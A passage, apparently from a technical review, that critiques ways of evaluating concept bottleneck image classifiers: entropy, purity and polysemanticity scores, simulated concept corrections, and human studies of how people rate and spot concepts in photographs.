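| SAIL, Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| SAIL, random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |
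| CLIP, relevant list | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| CLIP, Roman law | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| CLIP, random strings | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

The score separates the lists clearly with SAIL. With CLIP, the words from Roman law scored better than the bird attributes on CUB and GPT-3's list on Places365, and tied on ImageNet100, so someone building a CBM on CLIP would learn little from the score. Across four vision-language models and three datasets, the Roman law words had the lower entropy in 4 of 12 comparisons. Tapli and colleagues chose SAIL for their main results because its similarities are more spread out, and they warn that no single threshold suits every model.

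The entropy depends only on the differences between scores, because the shares always add up to 1. The flat photograph above would have the same entropy if all four of its scores were 5 or −5. A photograph that clearly shows many of the listed features can therefore do worse than one that shows a single feature. The entropy also doesn't measure whether the concept that stands out is the right one.

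Tapli and colleagues tried using entropy to clean up a list in which a quarter of the entries were random words and the rest were CUB attributes. They repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the deleted concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they deleted concepts at random. Both figures are puzzling, since about 25% of randomly deleted concepts should be random words. The percentages may measure something else, but either way this is weak evidence that entropy can find the bad concepts on a list.

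### Purity, separation and semantics

Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced three scores for the concepts assigned to each class. Their model, HybridCBM, starts with a list from a language model and adds concepts that it learns during training, which Liu and colleagues also translate into words with a language model. Let *m* be the average CLIP text vector of a class's concepts. The scores are:

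- Purity is the cosine similarity between *m* and the vector of the class name, averaged over classes.
- Separation is the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between the *m* vectors of different classes.
- Semantics is the share of concepts for which a language model answers yes when asked if the phrase is associated with its class.

Other researchers use "purity" for measures that need human labels. For example, *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) tests how well a model's learned representation of one concept predicts the true value of another.

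Cagliyan and colleagues used the three scores to compare concepts extracted from their captions with two other concept sets for CUB. GPT-3.5 answered the yes-or-no questions.

| | Purity | Separation | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, list from a language model | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| HybridCBM | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Concepts from captions | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The caption concepts match or beat the language model's list on all three scores. But none of the scores, as Cagliyan and colleagues define them, uses a photograph, so the comparison can't test the main argument for captions, which is that they describe what each image shows. "A loud, harsh cry" would probably count as valid because it is associated with crows, even though a photograph can't show a sound. The researchers had to tag examples by hand to show that older lists contain claims no one can check from a photograph,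 such as a bird's diet.

Each score also has its own weakness. Purity rewards closeness to the class name, so "crow-like bird" would score higher than "black wings". Label-free CBM, by contrast, deletes concepts that are too close to the name. Separation rewards lists that differ, so assigning each species a random dictionary word would score well, even though accurate lists for two similar sparrows should overlap. HybridCBM's score of 0.80 also comes partly from its training, which, as Cagliyan and colleagues point out, pushes the concepts of different classes apart. The semantics score depends on the judge's factual accuracy, and a language model that gets the origin of a bird's name wrong when writing a list may accept the same mistake when judging one.

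### AI models as judges

A judge that sees the photograph avoids some of these problems. When Pei and colleagues had three AI models rate their privacy concepts, the judges scored each concept against a particular image on this scale:

1. wrong or unrelated to the image
2. partly right, but with clear errors
3. broadly right, but vague or open to doubt
4. fits the image, and a viewer can confirm it by looking
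5. fits the image precisely and explains a good deal about it

The table gives the average for three ways of choosing concepts. In the middle row, the paper's system uses concepts picked at random from GPT-4o's candidates.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriCBMs | 3.61 | 4.03 | 3.50 |
| PriCBMs, random selection | 3.11 | 3.64 | 2.81 |
| LaBo | 2.89 | 3.64 | 2.61 |

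All three judges put PriCBMs first, which is better evidence than one judge's preference. But the absolute scores mean little, since Gemini gave LaBo 3.64, more than either of the other judges gave PriCBMs. The judges can also disagree about whether a concept fits the image at all. For one photograph, two judges gave the concept of a graduate in cap and gown hugging family a 4, and the third gave it a 1.

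The scale also mixes accuracy, visibility and explanatory value. It has no clear place for a concept that is correct but can't be confirmed from the photograph, and its wording doesn't mention whether a concept helps to identify private information. The study used only 12 photographs and had no human ratings for comparison, so it can't show whether the judges' preferences match people's. Extending it might be difficult because models might refuse to assess these photographs. In a separate experiment, Pei and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to classify photographs from the same dataset, and the models refused 74% and 92% of them, respectively.

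### Measuring mixed meanings

Methods that discover patterns in images before naming them need a different check. If a pattern responds to both dogs' noses and car wheels, no short name will describe it well. *CoE* (2025) argues that such mixed meanings make a concept ambiguous, especially when a person has to understand several concepts together. It also introduced a score for the problem, based on captions. Alshami and colleagues applied this score to five CBMs with discovered concepts, in four steps:

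1. Take the 15 images with the highest scores for the concept.
2. Use an attribution map to cut out the regions that contributed most.
3. Have a vision-language model describe each region in short phrases.
4. Merge phrases with the same meaning and compute the entropy of the result.

If *q* is the share of each distinct description and *A* is the number of distinct descriptions, the score is

caption entropy = −Σ q · log q / log A.

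The score runs from 0 for a single meaning to 1 for an even mixture. By this measure, all five models had very mixed concepts. CFM and MSAE, which both use a nested sparse autoencoder to learn broad and narrow concepts together, were among the worst. Yet the researchers who built these models had reported user studies in which people found the concepts coherent, and Alshami and colleagues thought the example images supported the users' judgment.

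The entropy score can be high even when every region shows the same thing. Suppose a pattern responds only to dogs' faces and the model writes 15 descriptions. If 11 are "a dog's face" and the other four are "a black nose", "brown fur", "a muzzle" and "a pet", the entropy is 0.59. If each of these five descriptions appears three times instead, the entropy is 1, the maximum. (These figures ignore an adjustment for concepts with very few descriptions.) The score can also be too low, because one word such as "wing" can cover both birds and aircraft. Alshami and colleagues add that the result depends on the cut-off chosen for the regions.

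Their alternative, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, avoids words. DINOv2, an image network that learned without text, turns the evidence in each of the 15 images into a vector. A clustering algorithm then sorts the vectors into two groups, then three, and so on up to six. For each vector, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

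s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the silhouette is 0.75 and the groups are well separated. If *a* is 0.50 and *b* is 0.55, the silhouette is only 0.09. The method averages the silhouettes for each grouping, keeps the grouping with the highest average, and counts the concept as mixed if that average reaches a chosen threshold. The model's score is the share of its concepts that are mixed. CFM and MSAE did best on this score, in line with the user studies.

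This score detects separate groups, so 15 unrelated regions may form no clear groups and be counted as having a single meaning. Alshami and colleagues also measure semantic coherence, the average cosine similarity between the region vectors, which would be low for unrelated regions. The table gives both measures for 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with a silhouette threshold of 0.10.

| Model | Concepts counted as mixed | Semantic coherence |
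|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.267 |
| DCBM | 38% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.349 |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 62% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.160 |

DCBM and *Discover-then-Name* have almost the same coherence, but 38% of the concepts are mixed in one and 62% in the other. A low share of mixed concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept's regions look alike.

### Is the visual score independently validated?

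Alshami and colleagues introduced the visual score because the caption score contradicted the user studies. The visual score's agreement with those studies is weak evidence that it works, because a score that disagreed with them would have been a poor replacement. The teams that built the models also ran the studies, and agreement that a model's concepts are generally coherent doesn't show that the score can tell good concepts from bad ones within that model.

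A new user study by Alshami and colleagues is a better test. In it, 45 people judged 60 concepts, each from five highlighted image regions. The participants agreed fairly well with one another, at 0.698 on the scale that Verma and colleagues used. Their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.513 with the visual score and 0.175 with the caption score. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the difference between these correlations to be statistically significant.

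The reported p-values suggest that the two correlations rest on different numbers of data points. The caption score has the smaller correlation but also the smaller p-value (0.002 against 0.023), which can't happen in an ordinary test if the number of data points is the same. The figures fit about 20 data points for the visual score and about 300 for the caption score. Perhaps the visual score was compared with average ratings of 20 concepts, and the caption score with individual people's ratings. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so that alone could make the visual score look better. Whether or not this guess is right, both scores need to be tested on the same data to show which is closer to human judgement.

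The visual score is also fairly robust to the choice of image network. When Alshami and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with two other networks, CFM and MSAE still had the fewest mixed concepts at low thresholds. At higher thresholds the differences shrank and some rankings changed, especially on CUB. The score has some support from people, but other researchers have yet to test it with the threshold fixed in advance and on models that weren't used to design it.

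### An abstract concept and an irrelevant one

Two invented cases show how the scores bear on the dispute about visibility. "Birthday party" is an abstract but useful concept in a classifier for kinds of events. Anyone can check "blurred background" in a bird classifier, but it depends on the camera, not the species. The entries are predictions from the definitions, since no one has run this comparison.

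| Score | "Birthday party" | "Blurred background" |
|---|---|---|
| Visualness | Passes | Passes |
| Entropy | Passes if it stands out in some photographs | Passes on the same condition |
| Purity | Passes if the class name is similar | Fails |
| Separation | Passes if few other classes have it | Passes if few other species have it |
| Semantics | Passes | Probably fails |
| AI judge with the photograph | Probably passes if the cues are clear | May pass as accurate and visible |
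| Caption entropy | May fail, because captions name cakes, balloons and hats | Probably passes |
| Visual clustering | May fail, because the cues look different | Probably passes |
| Semantic coherence | May fail for the same reason | Probably passes |

The irrelevant concept, the blurred background, would probably score low on purity and semantics, but neither score uses the photographs. It would probably score high on the three scores based on image regions, because one blurred background looks much like another. The useful concept, "birthday party", might score low on those three because its cues vary. Selecting concepts by the region scores would favour single objects and textures, whether or not they help to tell the classes apart. Adding the semantics score could remove the blurred background, but it wouldn't restore "birthday party". Someone would still have to look at the cakes, balloons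 and paper hats and judge that they belong together.

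## Simulated corrections of concept values

None of these automatic scores measures whether correcting a concept improves the prediction. Researchers usually test that by simulation, in which a program stands in for the person and replaces the detector's score for a concept with the recorded value. Most of the evidence that people can correct concept bottleneck models comes from these simulations.

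### The original experiment

Koh and colleagues called their program an oracle because it could supply the recorded value of any concept. It corrected one concept in every test image, then two, and so on, while the researchers tracked the error. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best with all ten concepts corrected, because its label predictor had learned from the same kind of values that the oracle supplies.

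A joint model trained with very little weight on the concept labels made slightly larger errors after it received the true concept values. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicted the label with a linear model, although the two were about equally accurate before corrections. They could not explain the difference. Most models with machine-written lists have a linear label predictor.

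On the bird photographs, the oracle corrected groups of related concepts in random order, and it had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. It skipped concepts about body parts that were out of view. Koh and colleagues still called the results optimistic, because the simulation assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

### Which concepts to correct first

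A random order wastes effort on scores that were already right. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing. The simplest starts with the concepts about which the detector is least certain. For a score *c* between 0 and 1, the priority is

s = 1 / |c − 0.5|,

so a score of 0.55 has a priority of 20 and a score of 0.95 a priority of about 2. Another rule estimates how much the prediction would change if the concept turned out to be present or absent, and weights the two cases by the detector's own probabilities.

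The oracle had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error on CUB when it corrected them in random order, but only 12 when it began with the least certain. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concept labels from experts, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller. Correcting the detector's largest mistakes first worked very well on both datasets, but nobody can use that rule in practice because it requires knowing the true values in advance.

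Correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB but left it at about 29% on SkinCon. CUB's concept labels are set per species, so supplying all 112 correct values effectively identifies the species.

Shin and colleagues give the black tern as an example. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. If a person sees a photograph of a black tern with white underparts and corrects the score to "white", the model may name the wrong species. The oracle would set the score to "black", and the model would name the right species.

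They also tested the practice of setting a concept to zero when the body part is out of view. They used only photographs for which the detector had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting level, because the label predictor treats a zero as "absent".

Species-level labels also complicate attempts to reuse corrections. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that stores each correction and reapplies it when a new image resembles the one originally corrected. On an augmented version of CUB, this raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, and from 5.0% to 88.7% among photographs that matched a stored mistake. But a stored correction for one crow contains the usual values for all crows, so applying it to a similar photograph comes close to labelling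 that photograph "crow".

### No recorded truth and no value for "present"

A machine-written list of concepts comes without recorded values, so an oracle has none to look up. For some phrases on the list, the image can't settle what the correct value is. *Clarity* (2026) notes that people can disagree even about whether an ordinary concept is present.

Even when the right answer is known, it isn't clear what number to enter. If the scores are probabilities, 1 means "present" and 0 means "absent", but CLIP similarities have no such endpoints. Several of the earlier methods count a concept as present when its similarity is between 0.2 and 0.3. Replacing a score of 0.25 with 1 would quadruple the concept's contribution, taking it far beyond anything in the label predictor's training data.

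For raw scores, Koh and colleagues set a concept to the 95th percentile of its scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". This works poorly for machine-written lists, because many of their concepts fit only one or two classes. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species. Suppose a concept applies to a single species and the detector ranks all 30 of its photographs at the top. The 95th percentile is then the score of the photograph ranked about 300th, which doesn't show the concept. That score is lower than the score of any of the 30 photographs that do, so a person who confirmed the concept as "present" in one of them could reduce a correct score.

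The average score of images that have the concept would be a better value, but finding those images requires labels. Debole and colleagues use labels in VH-CBM, which produces calibrated probabilities, so 1 and 0 again mean that a concept is present or absent.

In *Chat-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let people correct words instead of numbers. They argue that editing one of CLIP's scores rarely helps because the scores are so noisy and so many are active at once. They pass the names of the ten highest-scoring concepts to a large language model, which chooses among the classes that an ordinary CBM ranked highest. In one example from CUB, where the concepts came from a detector trained on human labels, the system misclassified a crested auklet as a rhinoceros auklet. It changed its answer when the user wrote that the eye was white and the bill orange-red.

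This removes the need for a number, but the label predictor is no longer a sum that a person can read. The language model also contains a good deal of information about birds. In another version of the example, the user mentions a forward-arching feather on the head, which nearly identifies the bird as a crested auklet.

LangCBM also uses text as the bottleneck. A vision-language model describes the visual concepts in an image, and a lightweight program extracts the concepts from the description and predicts the label. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports that LangCBM's accuracy after correction is high compared with other CBM designs, on both synthetic and real images. The vision-language model needs further training to predict the concepts accurately. This training presumably requires concept labels, so LangCBM may not help where there are none.

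### Robots with known concepts

Computer-generated images avoid the problem of missing truth, because the program that draws an image determines what is in it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues built a benchmark of cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A formula assigns each robot's type from features such as the shape of its head and feet and whether it has knees. An ordinary neural network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

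The researchers trained concept bottleneck models on five concept lists and then inserted the true concept values. They corrected a robot's values only if there was more than a 20% chance that new values would change its predicted type.

| Concept list | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the formula, true labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
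| Concepts an annotator would list, true labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

With concepts from the formula, the model overtook the ordinary network after a single correction. With the annotator's list, it never caught up. The training images showed only six of the ten kinds of feet, so the list had no concepts for the other four, and corrections couldn't add them. After all the corrections, the model was right about 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar ones.

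In the last three rows, which use Label-free CBM, true values made the predictions worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers. If the model treated a concept as present, they marked it present, which replaced its exact score with the 95th percentile. Accuracy on the corrected robots fell by 7.8 points with the language model's list, the same drop as with the true values. With the CLIP-labelled list, it fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 with the true values.

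Most of the damage therefore came from overwriting the score, whatever the new value was. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to leakage, meaning that the label predictor had been using fine differences between scores, which an edit erases. The percentile values may also contribute, since they can represent "present" and "absent" poorly. Repeating the test with several values would show how much each cause contributes. Either way, a person who makes a correct edit gets a worse prediction. Alshami and colleagues' intervention-risk score is meant to predict such failures without any edits.

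The same thing happened on real photographs. The table compares CBMs trained on human concept labels with Label-free CBMs, whose labels come from CLIP. The skin dataset, Derm7pt, has seven concepts labelled by clinicians. The bird test covers 25 species and uses the crowd workers' judgements of each photograph instead of the species-level vote.

| | No correction | A few concepts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
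| Skin, clinicians' labels | 69.0% | 73.6% (up to 2) | 83.8% |
| Skin, CLIP labels | 69.7% | 60.0% (up to 2) | 68.8% |
| Birds, human labels | 39.6% | 42.5% (up to 10) | 70.6% |
| Birds, CLIP labels | 84.8% | 83.3% (up to 10) | 44.5% |

The bird figures come from one training run. Some of the "true" values must also be wrong, because the crowd workers' judgements are noisy, but correcting concepts with them still raised the accuracy of the CBM with human labels by 31 points. Before correction, the Label-free CBM was far more accurate, at 84.8% to 39.6%, so someone choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the model that corrections make worse.

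### When the person doesn't know the value

Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who, unlike an oracle, is sometimes wrong and gets each concept right 80% of the time. With the concepts from the formula, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot. It rose only to 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept, because the extra corrections overwrote good scores with the expert's mistakes.

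They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, make the corrections from an image of each robot. It was also right about 80% of the time overall, but accuracy fell slightly, to 83.9% with one correction and 83.6% with all of them. The difference came from one concept, whether the robot has knees. The concept detector could not recognise knees in the small images it received, so this concept most needed correcting, but the language model's answers about it were also just guesses. When the researchers replaced only those answers with the expert's, accuracy with one correction rose to 88.5%.

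A person judging "loud music" from a photograph is in much the same position as the language model judging knees. She may judge every visible concept correctly and still not improve the concepts that the detector predicts least accurately. An experiment that inserts recorded values hides this problem, because those values include whether the music was loud.

### Adding a phrase to a caption

Caption Bottleneck Models predict the class from written descriptions, so a person can easily edit the input by adding a phrase. Cagliyan and colleagues tested this in each of three datasets on the 20 classes their model most often got wrong. They added the top-ranked concept of a photograph's true class to every caption of that photograph, then ran the same text classifier again. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

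No person looked at the photographs in this test, although the paper calls it human intervention. Choosing the phrase also required knowing the correct class. The method ranks a class's concepts by how much they raise the classifier's score for that class, so the top one is a strong hint at the answer. The phrase may not be true of the photograph, since the feature it describes could be out of view. Part of the gain must come from revealing the class, and the test can't show how much. With the hint, the model still misclassified 44.5% of these bird photographs.

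A control would have to choose the phrase without using the label. Researchers could take the five species the classifier scores highest and list the top concept of each. A person who doesn't know the species would mark which of the five phrases fit the photograph, and the researchers would add those. If accuracy on birds then rose by 5 points instead of 13.8, most of the original gain would have come from using the label. Researchers could also add the true species' phrase only to photographs in which the feature it describes is hidden. Any gain there would come from the phrase's link to the species, because the feature isn't visible.

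### From an oracle to a person

These simulations establish that a model's label responds to edits, and whether true values improve it. This is worth checking before recruiting participants, because even a careful user can't help a model that gets worse with true values. The simulations can't establish that a person would find the wrong score and enter the right value. An oracle can correct any score on the list, but a person first has to suspect one, perhaps from a display that shows only the five largest contributions. Steinmann and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that people give the correct value whenever the concept is visible. Koh and colleagues thought that a radiologist working with their model might outperform either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show it.

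Checking also takes time. The benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues includes a second task, in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and refers uncertain boards to a person. With an accuracy target of 99%, the standard CBM settled 79.8% of the boards alone. This rose to 84.0% when a person verified up to three concepts on each referred board, and to 88.5% when they verified all of them. After subtracting the person's own checks, the share of work saved was 81.9% with up to three concepts and 74.5% with all of them. On average, then, checking everything left the person with more work than checking nothing, though the 74.5% figure varied widely between training runs. These concepts also have definite answers that anyone can work out from a legible board, which may not be true of machine-written concepts.

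## How people judge concepts and explanations

Researchers who simulate corrections assume that a person looking at a photograph will enter the right value. Several teams have tested parts of that assumption by asking people to rate concepts, find them in photographs or choose between explanations. The participants weren't asked to make a decision with a model's help.

### True of the class, visible in the picture, or pleasing

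The phrase "a loud, harsh cry" is true of crows, but nobody can confirm it from a photograph. A reader may still like it as a reason for the label "crow" because it fits what she knows about crows. Ratings of concepts can therefore measure whether a phrase is true of the class, whether what it describes is visible in the photograph, or whether the rater likes the explanation.

Only judgements of whether a concept is visible in the photograph bear directly on whether its score is correct. Someone who knows about crows can throw out an absurd concept, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10", before anyone uses the list, but that knowledge doesn't show whether the detector scored a particular bird correctly. Liking an explanation is even weaker evidence, because a detector that recognises the species and fills in its usual features will produce explanations that sound right, and people may rate them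 highly for that reason.

### Which explanation people prefer

Srivastava and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to compare VLG-CBM's explanations with those of Label-free CBM and of the method by An Yan and colleagues. For each image, a worker saw the five concepts that contributed most in each of two models and chose the more reasonable set. Scores ran from 1 (a strong preference for the older method) to 5 (a strong preference for VLG-CBM), with 3 meaning a tie. Each comparison covered 200 images, with three workers per image.

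VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against Label-free CBM and 3.38 against the other method. With 600 ratings in each comparison, its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.54. The standard deviation would have been 1.41 if workers had given all five answers equally often, so many of them must have had strong preferences, some for VLG-CBM and others against it.

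"More reasonable" could mean that the concepts were visible, that they were true of the class, or just that they were easier to read. VLG-CBM's explanations list far fewer absent concepts, such as "NOT dark wingtips", and that alone might explain a small preference. Nobody asked the workers whether each concept was present in the image, so the study gives little evidence that they could have caught a wrong score.

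Srivastava and colleagues left LaBo out because its five largest concept contributions usually make up less than 0.01% of a prediction. Someone who found those five concepts reasonable would still have seen almost nothing of what determined the label.

### Ratings of LaBo's concepts

Yang and colleagues ran a larger evaluation of their own method, LaBo, with 477 workers on the same site. In each of 11 datasets, they sampled up to 20 classes and took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three workers judged each concept. A worker read the phrase, looked at 12 photographs and ticked every one that had a part or aspect the phrase described. Two of the photographs were controls from other classes, and the other ten depended on the measure:

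- For factuality, they were photographs of the class the concept belongs to.
- For groundability, they were the photographs that CLIP scored highest for the phrase.

Factuality and groundability are each the share of the ten photographs that workers ticked. Yang and colleagues use "red" as an example in their conference slides. "Red" should score high on factuality for the class "apple" and low for "banana". Its groundability depends on whether the photographs that CLIP ranks as most red also look red to people.

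Workers could also mark a phrase as non-visual, nonsensical or containing words they didn't know, and Yang and colleagues counted the mark if at least two of the three workers agreed. The table compares LaBo with two altered versions, one that selects each class's concepts at random from GPT-3's candidates and one that starts the label predictor from random weights. Normally, LaBo's starting weights favor the concepts that GPT-3 wrote for the class.

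| Average over 11 datasets | Factuality | Groundability | Non-visual | Nonsensical | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Random selection | 22.8% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

Yang and colleagues describe LaBo's concepts as "largely understandable, visual, and factual". The low shares of invalid phrases support "understandable" and "visual" better than a factuality of 24% supports "factual". But factuality depends on whether a concept is visible as well as true, so that figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the concepts are false. One of the top concepts for the arctic tern, "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", is true, but no photograph of a tern shows it. Other concepts were plainly false, such as "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which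 was among the top three for "horse" in CIFAR-10. GPT-3 presumably wrote it for the truck.

Factuality also varied by subject. It was 37.8% for human actions, 28.0% for birds and 11.5% for flowers. The top three concepts for the Barberton daisy were its plant family, the city it is named after, and the dandelion's scientific name. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of what GPT-3 wrote about flowers was non-visual.

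Groundability is more relevant to checking, because LaBo uses CLIP's similarity as the concept score. Workers ticked an average of only 1.4 of the ten photographs with the highest scores for a concept, so a person checking those scores would usually disagree with them. Selecting concepts at random made them easier for people to confirm, raising groundability to 22.5%, but it lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 59.2% with one training photograph per class. Yang and colleagues suggest that groundability was lower with their own selection method because it favours specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to match.

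The ratings are noisy. Pairs of workers agreed about 70% of the time, and Yang and colleagues discarded 18% of the answers because the worker had ticked a control photograph. They meant this rule to catch careless workers, but it can also remove correct answers. For example, if the phrase is "black and white markings" and the control shows a magpie, an attentive worker will tick it.

The 4.8% is the closest published figure for the share of non-visual items on a machine-written list, though it covers only the most heavily weighted concepts. It is probably too low, because the instructions gave "member of the genus lilium and the family liliaceae" as the example of unknown words, so workers would have put similar botanical facts in that category instead of "non-visual". Other errors raised the figure. For example, workers marked "small and black" as non-visual for CIFAR-10, probably because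 the tiny images were too blurred to judge.

### Concepts from dictionaries and encyclopedias

For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues also built concept lists from Wikipedia sentences and from definitions in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, using the same steps they applied to GPT-3's text. Workers rated GPT-3's concepts significantly higher on factuality and groundability, and marked fewer of them as invalid.

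Accuracy was nearly the same with all three sources of concepts, so it would not have revealed this difference. When trained on all the training photographs, the classifier reached 83.97% with GPT-3's concepts, 84.07% with Wikipedia's and 83.93% with WordNet's. Yang and colleagues found that the concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia lay closer to the class names in CLIP's vector space, which suggests that many of them restated the name instead of describing what the thing looks like.

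The result doesn't show that language models write better concepts than people do, because people didn't write those definitions and articles to describe photographs. In a fairer comparison, people would list the visible features of each class, and other people would rate these lists and the model's without knowing the source of each.

### Finding concepts in a photograph

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether people can supply concept values. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people on Mechanical Turk photographs of places such as shops, towns and homes. Participants in three groups marked each concept on a list of 8, 16 or 32 as present or absent. A weighted sum of the marked concepts gave each of four possible classes a score, which changed as the person marked the list. The explanations had the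 same form as a CBM's, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had fitted them to an ordinary scene classifier. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

| Concepts to judge | Median time per photograph | Present concepts found | Right class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
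| None, examples only | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

The concepts in these explanations were mostly ordinary visible things such as "bed", "sofa" and "lamp", but people still missed more than a quarter of those present when they had eight concepts to look for, and over 40% when they had 32. The time they spent on each concept fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4, so they may have missed more partly because they rushed. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 percentage points.

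The figures account only for concepts people missed, so someone who marked every concept as present would have scored 100%. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report how often people marked concepts that weren't there. Some of the misses may be small objects that the dataset's labellers had looked for more patiently.

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the right class scored highest when the scores came from the participant's own marks. The study used only photographs for which correct marks would always give the right class the highest score, so mistakes in spotting visible objects alone produced a wrong class for more than a third of the photographs. An oracle, by definition, makes none of these mistakes. The test is harsher than normal use of a CBM, in which a person changes a few scores that she doubts and leaves the rest to the detector.

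Longer lists took more time and led to more misses, but the share of correct classes stayed about the same, possibly because the added concepts had too little weight to change the result. The concept groups also did only slightly better than people who looked at example photographs, and looking at photographs took less time.

### How many concepts are too many

In the second part of the study, participants chose how long they wanted an explanation to be. They saw examples with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, along with bars showing what share of the model's predictions each length explained correctly. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33% of participants, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4.

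Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, and later researchers cite this as the limit. That limit is high given the answers, since 73% of participants chose 16 or fewer. It is also based on what participants said they preferred, and they could not choose a number between 32 and 64. Participants had little background in machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that a developer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer explanation.

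The finding has influenced how others design their studies. Bogani and colleagues gave their models only six concepts, and Furby and colleagues showed their concepts in a scrollable list so that participants saw only some at first.

Most machine-written lists are far beyond this range. At 1.4 seconds per concept, judging all 211 of Label-free CBM's bird concepts would take about five minutes per photograph, and judging the 4,500 or so in its ImageNet model would take almost two hours. A long list can be manageable if each decision uses only a few of its concepts. Label-free CBM has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, but the model chooses the label with the highest score, and each label has its own concepts, so comparing only two classes can already involve 50 to 70.

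In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted the concepts that affect at least one class's score for a given photograph. They compared Label-free CBM with their own method, which finds concepts inside a trained network and, for each image, switches off those that score below a learned threshold.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM: used / available | Schrodi and colleagues: used / available |
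|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4,238 / 4,521 | 21 / 3,000 |
| CUB | 212 / 212 | 81 / 200 |
| Places365 | 1,820 / 2,008 | 51 / 1,825 |

On ImageNet, the model with shorter explanations had an accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 78.1% for Label-free CBM. However, only the ImageNet model falls below 32 concepts, and its concepts have no names. Schrodi and colleagues named them by hand for a case study of ten classes, and they regard the need for manual naming as the method's main limitation. For the other concepts, a reader has to look at the images that activate each one and work out what they have in common. Interpreting 21 unnamed concepts this way could take longer than reading 32 phrases.

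### Which concepts people would choose

A designer could keep explanations short by letting each user choose the concepts. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a CBM that can classify birds from any subset of 28 kinds of feature, such as wing colour or bill shape, without retraining. The researchers then showed 30 people in the United States 30 photographs each from CUB and asked which of the 28 kinds of feature were relevant to identifying the species in each photograph.

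The choices varied widely. When several people judged the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. For one bird, one participant chose only bill shape, head pattern and wing pattern. Another chose eight features, and only bill shape was on both lists.

Barker and colleagues gave the model only the features people had selected and measured its accuracy. At every list length, the model was less accurate than with the same number of features chosen at random. It did far better with features chosen by an algorithm that started with all 28 and repeatedly dropped the least useful one. With only six of these, it reached its best accuracy, 76.1%. People often chose general features such as shape and bill length, which the algorithm seldom kept. They rarely chose nape colour or the colour under the tail, and some had trouble understanding these terms.

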